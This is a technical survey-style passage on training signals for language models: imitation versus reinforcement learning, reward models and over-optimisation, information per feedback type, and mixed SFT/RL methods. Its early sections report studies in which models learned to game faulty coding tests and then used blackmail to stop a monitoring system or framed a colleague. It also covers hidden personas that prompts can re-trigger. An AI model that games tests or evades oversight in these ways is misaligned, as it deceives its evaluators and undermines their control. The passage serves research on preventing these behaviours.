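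These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, but Jose and Stastny (2026) tested inoculation with reinforcement learning in *Shallow Beliefs*. They gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so an honest solution would fail. The system prompt hinted at ways to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests ran. They then checked whether the model would misbehave in unrelated situations, for example by using blackmail to stop the introduction of a monitoring system or by framing a colleague for a financial violation.

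Models that learned to cheat also became more misaligned in these situations. Models whose prompt described cheating as acceptable learned to cheat too, but their misalignment scores were close to those of models that had never learned to cheat. The reward for passing the tests and the exploit it reinforced were the same, but the prompt gave the exploit a different meaning. However, Jose and Stastny note that an external replication by Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models it tested.

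Part of the effect may come from training under a fixed prompt, whether or not that prompt gives permission. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, by Riché and Warncke, points out that such training can tie what the model learns to the prompt, so removing the prompt weakens good habits as well as bad ones. This could explain why inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish also weakened its use of capitals. But it cannot explain everything, because irrelevant instructions did much worse in the experiments by Wichers and colleagues. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* also reports that relevant prompts worked better than placebo prompts. In three models with 6.9 billion parameters, strong inoculation reduced broad misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%.

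More seriously, other prompts can still elicit the behaviour. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) trained GPT-4.1 on data that gave it Hitler's biography without naming him. Without inoculation, the model said its name was Hitler in 31% of answers to a question in the training format. Training with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" reduced this to almost zero in most runs. Putting that instruction back in the prompt raised it to nearly 100%, and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" could bring the persona back.

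In another experiment, training a model on its own outputs reduced the problem but did not remove it. GPT-4.1 learned to give false answers to trivia questions when instructed to. When the same instruction accompanied unrelated questions, 11.6% of its answers were misaligned if it had trained on its own false answers, compared with 21.6% if it had trained on another model's. Training on self-generated answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

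A prompt's wording only roughly predicts whether it will bring the behaviour back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts were more likely to do so if they put the model in an internal state similar to its state during training. This similarity was a better predictor than similarity in wording or meaning, although the evidence is correlational and covers two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models.

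Africa and Holmes tried to make the training prompt unavailable to users. They taught a frozen model a new token for the bad behaviour, used it as the training instruction, and removed it before deployment. In a test with reckless sports advice, typing the ordinary English instruction produced misaligned answers 32% of the time after a standard form of inoculation and 0.1% of the time after the new method. The method failed on sycophancy and harassment. An attack that used the model's weights also brought the bad behaviour back in two of three models. Compared with standard inoculation, the behaviour was almost as strong in one of these models and about half as strong in the other. Africa and Holmes conclude that their method hides the behaviour instead of deleting it.

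Developers already use inoculation in large-scale training. According to Africa and Holmes, Anthropic used it in the riskier parts of Claude Opus 4.6's training, and as a second line of defence against misaligned generalisation in Claude Mythos Preview. Testing a model without the training prompt can show that inoculation has made the unwanted behaviour less common by default, but finding out what else triggers it requires testing many other prompts.

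### What the trained model pursues

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that a model trained to earn a reward need not have that reward as its goal. He defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. An agent can meet this definition without explicitly representing reward.

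Turner's argument starts from policy-gradient training, where the reward is a number that multiplies an update and strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action. Suppose a developer rewards a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. If the robot does this by recognising rubbish and moving towards it, the reward strengthens those tendencies. A desire for the reward itself can grow only if something like that desire already influences the robot's actions.

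Later, the robot may learn that pressing a button would also produce the reward. Turner argues that it would have little reason to press it, because its existing goals are about rubbish. It might even avoid the button, since pressing it could change those goals and leave more rubbish on the floor. Theorems that guarantee convergence to a reward-maximising policy do not rule this out, because they assume far more exploration than a real agent could survive.

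Turner answers the objection that training selects policies with high reward by arguing that it selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward in training. If the robot earns a reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then a desire for reward, a desire to reach the goal and a desire to reach red objects all fit the training data equally well. He also points out that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that care about genetic fitness as such.

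*Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* adds that developers also select for reward, since they choose architectures, algorithms and training data partly because they produce high rewards, and discard methods that do not. An algorithm designed to maximise reward across many games may therefore produce policies that look more like reward maximisers than those from a simple research algorithm. One commenter on the essay doubted that this selection would be strong enough to make a policy care about reward.

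Selection by developers explains why successful models earn high rewards in training, but it doesn't identify the models' goals if several possible goals would earn the same training reward. The implicit reward doesn't identify them either, because every policy with the right support is optimal for some reward, regardless of which computations produce its answers.

The experiment by Jose and Stastny comes close to Turner's test for a reward optimiser. Its coding problems had incorrect tests, so a model had to choose between solving the problem and earning the reward. The models that learned to cheat eventually did so almost every time, which is how Turner's definition requires them to behave, at least on those problems.

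But the way the models came to do this fits Turner's account. The prompt described the exploits, so the models did not need a general desire for reward to discover them, and training strengthened the exploits they tried. Turner's essay mainly concerns agents without pretraining, and he says he has not analysed how starting from a language model would change the argument. A language model has already learned about tests, graders and cheating, so thoughts about the score can influence its answers from the start of training. Reward-seeking can therefore develop more easily through the mechanism he describes.

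Evidence from other prompts makes a general desire for reward less likely. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two models learned to exploit a loophole nearly 100% of the time when the training prompt included "If you do this without errors, the test will pass perfectly." Removing that sentence almost eliminated the exploit. A model with a general desire for reward should have kept using the loophole, unless it needed the sentence to notice the loophole.

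A model's statements about cheating are also an unreliable guide to what it has learned. Jose and Stastny trained a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find faults in training environments. The model then expressed this view, defended it in debates and approved more of its own cheating. But after reinforcement learning, it became more misaligned than models that learned to cheat without the documents. Its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a misalignment scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models. Using the same statement as a prompt during training did reduce misalignment.

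### Whether imitation is safer

These results bear on a long-running dispute about whether developers should prefer imitation to reinforcement learning. The case for imitation is that examples constrain how a model reaches its goal. A reward for a distant outcome leaves more room for methods that its designers did not anticipate. For example, a simulated robot rewarded for the distance it travels might learn to walk, or it might exploit an error in the physics program and launch itself across the landscape. Training it to copy recordings of walking makes the launch much less likely.

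The constraint is only as good as the examples. If a policy trained by reinforcement learning cheats, a second model that accurately imitates its outputs will cheat too. Wichers and colleagues' uninoculated model learned to hard-code answers by imitating examples, without receiving a reward. Reinforcement learning can also produce the same gradient as supervised training when the weights are chosen to match, so knowing which algorithm was used is not enough to determine how safe the resulting model is.

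Imitation does let the developer inspect and filter the examples before training, which is an advantage over a reward that keeps reinforcing new outputs. But the filtering has to be very thorough. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. When 20% of the examples were insecure code, at most 0.4% of the model's answers in standard tests were misaligned. But when a system prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string, 22.3% were misaligned, even though the questions had nothing to do with security.

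Imitating harmless examples can also have this effect. Tan and colleagues found some broad misalignment after fine-tuning on unusual tastes in art and music, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. They also tested inoculation against subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's traits from data that do not visibly express them. A developer could read every example and still miss either problem.

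Training on prediction can also reward cheating if the model can see the answer. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* describes a hypothetical human captive whom aliens train to predict their language, operating on the person's brain after each mistake. The captive notices that the aliens have left the answers in view and copies them, so the training seems successful until someone removes the answers. A language model could similarly learn to rely on labels that leak into its context. Secure scoring therefore requires controlling what the model can see.

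Reinforcement learning covers methods with very different risks. A reward computed from a distant outcome can reinforce a strategy that no human understands, while a person who reads the whole answer can reject a strategy that looks unacceptable. But human reviewers can also reward flattery or convincing lies. A model trained on a fixed set of scored outputs has less opportunity to discover new exploits than one trained on its own fresh attempts.

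If reinforcement learning makes a model more useful, a developer who avoids it may need a more capable base model to do the same work. That base model could be more dangerous, especially if somebody later applies reinforcement learning to it. A fair comparison would therefore test equally useful models, trained with and without reinforcement learning, in unfamiliar contexts, including ones that resemble their training data.

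## Choosing a training signal

A developer usually has to choose a signal before having two finished models to compare. The choice depends on what people can supply, which answers the developer wants, and how often the model already gives those answers.

Can people write a good answer, or only recognise one? If they can write it, the model can learn answers that it would never have sampled. If they can only recognise it, the developer needs comparisons, ratings or a checking program, and the model has to produce the good answer before anyone can approve it. (A separate reward model then has the further advantage that judging may be easier to learn than writing.)

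The choice also depends on whether the developer wants one particular answer, any correct answer, or a spread of answers. If only "29" is acceptable, examples and an exact-match reward have the same optimum. If any prime is acceptable, a correctness reward fits the aim better than examples of "29" alone. If the developer wants a spread of answers, they need example data with that spread, or a KL penalty towards a policy that already has it.

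Ratings need a common scale. Several raters can score the same fifty answers to test whether they share one. If one rater's scores are always a point lower, subtracting each rater's average solves the problem. If the raters rank the answers differently, no rescaling will help, and asking them to compare answers instead would produce the same disagreement.

For a correctness reward, the pass rate matters most. When training subtracts the average reward of a group of samples, the group produces an update only if it contains both right and wrong answers. Such groups are rare when the pass rate is near 0 or 1.

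Finally, the developer should check how much of the output the grader evaluates. Suppose a model is asked for a prime number and answers "29, since every odd number is prime." A grader that checks only the number will accept this, and the update will reinforce the false reason along with the right answer.

### How much each signal tells the learner

Information theory provides a measure of how much a model could learn from a signal. Learning that an event with probability q has happened gives −log₂ q bits of information, so the result of a fair coin toss gives one bit.

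Suppose the developer accepts only one of three answers, and the model's probabilities of giving each answer, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, are also its probabilities that each is correct. Seeing the correct answer gives 1.30 bits of information on average, and a pass-or-fail result on one sampled answer gives 0.89. With only two possible answers, the signals would be equally informative, because a fail would show that the other answer is correct. With 1,000 equally likely answers, seeing the correct one gives 10 bits and a pass-or-fail result gives 0.01.

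A comparison gives at most one bit of information, and usually less because raters are unreliable. If people pick the better answer 73% of the time and the developer has no idea beforehand which answer is better, one comparison gives 0.16 bits about which it is.

The gap is wider for long texts, because every token of an example adds information. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that a model can learn at most 16 bits per token early in pretraining and about 3 bits by the end. A pass-or-fail result gives at most one bit, even if the answer has thousands of tokens.

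Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* applies this count to a reinforcement learning run with about 10,000 mathematics problems and 32 samples per problem. At one bit per sample, the run supplies at most 320,000 bits. This suggested that LoRA, which trains small matrices added to a frozen network, would have enough capacity even at its smallest setting, with 3 million parameters. In the experiments, it performed as well as training the whole network.

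Even 320,000 bits may be an overestimate. The results for a problem depend only on the sampled answers and the answer key. If the key is a whole number from 0 to 999, the results can provide at most 10 bits of information about it, however many answers are sampled.

Bits per token is a poor guide to the speed of learning, though. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) points out that fine-tuning on a model's own successful answers is not orders of magnitude faster than the policy gradient, although it provides a signal at every token. One reason is that the model could already write these answers. The new information is that each one passed, which is worth −log₂ 0.4 = 1.32 bits at a pass rate of 0.4, however long it is.

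Examples from another author contain new text, but much of it may be irrelevant to the task. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, argue that supervised training has to store all of this text because nothing marks the useful parts, whereas rewards correlate only with features that affect success. To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K by adjusting only a very few numbers, each of which controlled a fixed random change to the network.

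| Trained parameters | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Supervised training worked best with at least a million parameters. This fits the argument, but the experiment also changed who wrote the training text, because the examples were not the model's own answers. Some of the improvement may come from learning the expected format. The same untrained model scored 88.2% in a second set of experiments with a different setup.

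### A budget of 100 hours

Suppose a developer can pay for 100 hours of a mathematician's time, under these assumptions:

- Writing a worked solution takes 30 minutes. It has 500 tokens, and the model finds each one surprising enough to be worth one bit.
- Comparing two solutions takes 5 minutes, and the mathematician picks the better one 73% of the time.
- Writing a problem with a whole-number answer from 0 to 999 takes 6 minutes. The model samples 32 answers to each, and a program checks them.

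| Use of the 100 hours | Amount | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Worked solutions | 200 | 100,000 bits, mostly about wording |
| Comparisons | 1,200 | 190 bits about which solution is better |
| Problems with answer keys | 1,000 | At most 10,000 bits about the answers |

The third row depends on the pass rate. At a pass rate of 1%, 32 results give at most 2.6 bits per problem, or 2,600 in total, and at zero they give nothing. A developer whose model almost always fails should therefore buy worked solutions first. If the model already succeeds 40% of the time, problems with answer keys are probably the better buy, because the model can keep trying them as it changes. The computing power this requires is easy to overlook, since generating 32 answers of 500 tokens to each problem takes 16 million tokens for a single pass.

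Comparisons look inefficient here mainly because long solutions take time to read. If raters compared short answers instead, at ten seconds per comparison, 100 hours would yield 36,000 comparisons and about 5,800 bits.

The best kind of feedback to collect can also change during training. Jeon and colleagues propose choosing, at each point, the kind with the highest expected information gain. In their simulation, demonstrations provided a lot of information at first but soon added little, while comparisons were slower but eventually provided more. This supports the usual order of demonstrations first and comparisons later.

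Whether written examples or comparisons are more informative depends on how reliably people choose. In a simple case, a person chooses among 1,000 possible answers by the exponential choice rule with reliability λ, and one answer is better than the rest by one point. At λ = 1, she writes the best answer only 0.3% of the time but picks it in 73% of comparisons with another answer. At λ = 10, she writes it 96% of the time, and a single example is as informative as many comparisons. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) gives a formal example in which the more informative kind of feedback changes with reliability.

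Larian and colleagues found an advantage for unlimited comparisons. Part of it comes from ranking outputs that start from different situations. Language-model comparisons nearly always use two answers to the same prompt, so they lack that part of the advantage.

### How far a reward model's error can spread

A developer who buys comparisons usually trains a reward model on them, and the policy then learns from its mistakes as well. The harm is the regret, the difference in true expected reward between the best policy available and the one that training produces. Let r be the true reward and r̂ the reward model. Let π* be the best policy for r and π̂ the best for r̂. Since π̂ scores at least as well as π* under r̂,

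E_π*[r] − E_π̂[r] ≤ E_π*[r − r̂] + E_π̂[r̂ − r]

The right side adds the amount by which r̂ underrates the best policy's answers to the amount by which it overrates the trained policy's. If every score were within ε of the truth, the regret could not exceed 2ε. But a test of a reward model measures its average error on a particular set of answers. For answers from a different policy, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

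E_π[r̂ − r] ≤ √E_π₀[(r̂ − r)²] × √E_π₀[(π/π₀)²]

The first factor is the typical error on the reference policy's answers. The second is 1 when the policy is the same as the reference policy, and it grows without limit as the policy shifts towards answers that the reference policy rarely gives.

Suppose the reference policy also answers "33" once in 10,000 samples. The reward model gives this wrong answer a score of 5 and scores every other answer correctly, so the typical error is only 0.05. For a policy that always answers "33", the second factor is 100, so the bound is 5, which equals the actual error.

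The table shows the optimal policy under a KL penalty as β decreases.

| β | Probability of "33" | Average reward-model score | True pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.0001 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 2.43 | 0.51 |
| 0.25 | 0.9995 | 5.00 | below 0.001 |

The reward model's score keeps rising while the true pass rate rises and then collapses, which is called over-optimisation. The KL penalty prevents this only while β is large compared with the reward model's worst error, which a developer rarely knows. A test on 10,000 of the reference policy's answers would contain the answer "33" about once. Fresh human judgements of the trained policy's answers would expose the problem much sooner, within a handful of answers at β = 0.5.

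### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

A small error doesn't guarantee useful training either. Suppose a reward model scores "27" at 0.50 and both primes at 0.51. It ranks every wrong answer below every right one, but its average policy-gradient update is a hundredth of the update for rewards of 0 and 1. With a step size of 1, one update raises the pass rate from 0.400 to 0.401. With the same step size, a less accurate reward model that scores "29" at 1 and everything else at 0 raises it to 0.48.

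Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that this happens generally. They show that the time needed to raise the true reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the initial reward variance, which is the spread of the rewards over the policy's own answers to a prompt. The bound does not include the reward model's accuracy, because accuracy depends only on the order of the answers.

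In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues used a separate, high-quality reward model to stand in for the true reward. They labelled comparisons with it, trained five reward models on these labels, and then trained Pythia-2.8B on each. The five differed in how many of their comparisons used answers from the initial policy; the rest came from UltraFeedback. They also made a sixth reward model by shrinking the gaps between the true rewards without changing their order. The table shows three of the five, the sixth model and the true reward, all normalised to the same scale.

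| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comparisons from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, flattened | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The flattened reward was perfectly accurate, but training on it raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. In the first couple of epochs, training on an imperfect reward model beat training on the true reward. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect models and sometimes fell. Reward models that were accurate on UltraFeedback but not on the policy's own answers tended to cause this over-optimisation.

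After one epoch, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with the reward variance and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. These correlations come from very few reward models, one of which was deliberately flattened. The slow training also depends partly on the algorithm. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which would cancel a uniform shrinking of the gaps between rewards, but this would not help if the reward model gave almost the same score to all the answers the policy is likely to produce and separated only the rare ones.

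Razin and colleagues then tried public reward models on several language models, and the best reward model differed from one language model to another. The one with the highest variance raised its own score most everywhere, but it was too inaccurate to raise the true reward as much. A leaderboard score is therefore not enough to choose a reward model. The developer should sample answers from the policy to be trained and check both the accuracy and the spread of their scores. (For picking the best of N finished answers, the spread doesn't matter, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.)

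### Training on examples and rewards together

Developers can also combine signals. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) added gradients from pretraining text to the reinforcement learning gradients in each minibatch.

Lv and colleagues write the gradients of many such methods in one form:

M × (Â/d) × ∇π(y|x)

In the gradient M(Â/d)∇π(y|x), Â is the advantage, d is a probability to divide by, and M is a mask that switches off updates considered unstable. Supervised fine-tuning sets M and Â to 1 and d to the current probability π(y|x), which gives ∇log π. GRPO computes Â from the rewards of a group of sampled answers and sets d to the probability that the answer had when the model sampled it. Some mixed methods set d to 1 for demonstrations, which gives ∇π, the same gradient as Dynamic Fine-Tuning. The formula is a useful summary of the design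 choices, but it doesn't specify where the answer y comes from.

Lv and colleagues' method, HPT, chooses between the signals for each problem. The model samples eight answers. If the number of correct answers is at or below a threshold, the model takes a cross-entropy step on a worked solution. Otherwise, it takes a reinforcement learning step on its samples. The threshold was zero for Qwen models and two for Llama. With a threshold of zero, a problem with pass rate p gets a supervised step with probability (1 − p)⁸, which is 92% at a pass rate of 0.01 and 2% at 0.4. Lv and colleagues derive HPT from a common objective that gives worked solutions a fixed weight, but HPT does not follow the gradient of that objective because the probability of a supervised step changes with the model.

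The rule is still sensible, since it uses examples where rewards provide no signal, and HPT beat every method that Lv and colleagues compared it with. But *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) found that software bugs had weakened the supervised baselines in this line of research. Training programs often split a batch into parts and add up the gradients, but one widely used library passed on only the first part's gradient. A second, less harmful bug gave tokens unequal weights when the parts had different lengths. In a controlled test on six benchmarks, fixing both bugs raised the supervised score from 48.3 to 54.0.

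The figures below are averages on six mathematics benchmarks for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Training | Lv and colleagues | Limozin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 44.5 | 52.2 |
| Examples, then reinforcement learning | 46.5 | 57.0 |
| HPT | 52.7 | – |

With Llama-3.1-8B, the corrected two-stage method scored 43.7, compared with 21.5 for HPT. Llama was weak at mathematics at the start, so rewards were rare until supervised training brought its share of correct samples to about 60%, which is where reinforcement learning began. With only 50 steps of reinforcement learning instead of 500, the two-stage method still beat the mixed methods on mathematics and used less computation.

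Limozin and colleagues did not rerun HPT, and another mixed method, SRFT, kept a small lead on science and general knowledge (62.5 against 59.9). Mixing may still help in some cases, but their results remove most of the published evidence that it beats running the stages in order, so a developer should start with the simpler procedure.

### Why rewards help after next-token prediction

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) explains why the two-stage order works, using a task simple enough to analyse. The input is a list of numbers, each 1 or −1, and the answer is their product. A share ℓ of the training texts gives the running product after each number, and the rest give only the final product.

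The long texts are easy to learn from because each step needs only one multiplication. Learning the product of 50 numbers in one step is extremely hard, so the model guesses when it answers briefly. Cross-entropy training reproduces the mixture of long and short texts, so the model writes long, correct answers with probability ℓ and short guesses otherwise. Its sampled accuracy is (1 + ℓ)/2.

Taking the most probable token at each position gives a worse result. A long answer begins by repeating the first number, and a short guess matches that number half the time. Once the model has written that number, continuing has weight ℓ and stopping has weight (1 − ℓ)/2. The model therefore continues only if ℓ is above one third. Below that, it always stops early and is right half the time, however accurate its probabilities are.

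A correctness reward fixes this quickly. Long answers always pass and short ones pass half the time, so each round of training on the correct samples doubles the odds of a long answer. The share of long answers rises from 10% to 18%, 31% and then 47%, crossing the threshold in the third round.

In experiments with 50 numbers and ℓ = 0.25, small transformers still did no better than guessing after about ten million training texts. Reinforcement learning then raised accuracy to 100% with a small fraction of that number of samples. Reinforcement learning could fail if it started before the model had learned the long method well.

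The model could already produce correct, detailed solutions, and the reward changed how often it did. This explanation assumes that the pretraining data contain such solutions, even if they are rare.

### Whether supervised training generalises worse

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) made the broader claim that supervised fine-tuning memorises its data while reinforcement learning finds rules that transfer. In its most dramatic result, as reported by Lambert, a navigation task used absolute directions (such as north) in training and relative ones (such as left) in the test. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy per step on the test version from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised training lowered it to 1.3% because the model kept answering in absolute directions.

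Other tasks show similar failures. *MEM1* (2025) compares agents that answer several questions in one session. When given six questions, the agent trained by reinforcement on two at a time averaged 1.63 exact matches. The supervised agent averaged 0.09, although it had also trained on one and three at a time. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) presents a theory of how models learn to find paths through a network. A supervised model learns which next point tends to occur with a given position and destination, so it can't join parts of known paths into a new one.

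None of this shows that the cross-entropy loss itself causes the failure. In the original study, reinforcement learning needed prior supervised training to keep the model's output format stable. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reproduces the failure and suggests a cause in the training data. Models followed changed instructions early in supervised training but later lost this ability, possibly because every example used the same prompt template. If the instruction never varies, a model can ignore it without increasing its loss.

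*The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) instead attributes memorisation to the objective, because the failure persisted with examples of different quality. One can test this by keeping the loss and changing the data more thoroughly, as Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on these from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised training on one correct answer per problem did worse, whether the answers came from a larger model or from the reinforcement-trained model, though answers from the reinforcement-trained model worked better.

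However, reinforcement learning had used eight answers per problem. Supervised training nearly matched its performance when given the same number of correct answers, about 39,000, and fully matched it when about 98,000 incorrect answers were added to equal the total used in reinforcement learning. With 90% of the answers from the reinforcement-trained model and 10% from the larger one, supervised training outperformed reinforcement learning.

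Wrong answers helped, which is odd because cross-entropy trains the model to copy them all. Hou and colleagues suggest that these answers still contain useful steps. They also found that larger datasets covered more of the rare solution methods, and that models trained on these datasets used those methods more often on the other tasks.

The results are strong evidence against blaming the loss, but they don't show that reinforcement learning is unnecessary. The best examples came from a model trained with reinforcement learning, and the winning mixture also included examples from a larger model that was not used in the reinforcement learning. Some of the measured differences may reflect answer format. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test where guessing scores about 10%, the model trained on the larger model's answers scored 1.1%, so it probably didn't give its answers in the expected format.

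Without settling the dispute, developers can vary the wording of the prompts, collect several solutions to each problem, and take many of those solutions from a model close to the one in training. This last step should also limit forgetting.

### Assumptions, failures and warning signs

| Signal | Main assumption | Typical failure | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers | The model should give the answers that the writers give, about as often | The model copies mistakes or ignores changed instructions | The loss falls, but so does accuracy on reworded prompts |
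| Ratings | A score means the same for every rater and prompt | The reward reflects the raters' habits | Raters' averages differ on a shared set of answers |
| Comparisons, with a reward model | One reward explains the choices and stays accurate as the policy changes | Over-optimisation | The reward model's score rises, but fresh human judgements do not improve |
| Comparisons, with DPO | The comparisons cover the answers that the policy might give | Probability moves to answers that nobody compared | Preferred answers become less probable along with rejected ones |
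| Correct-or-not reward | The checker is right, and the model sometimes succeeds | No signal, exploits of the checker, or loss of variety | Most groups are all right or all wrong, or pass@k falls below the untrained model's |
| A teacher's log-probabilities | The teacher's choices also suit the student | The student copies the teacher's errors, or starts solutions that it can't finish | The divergence from the teacher falls, but the pass rate does not rise |
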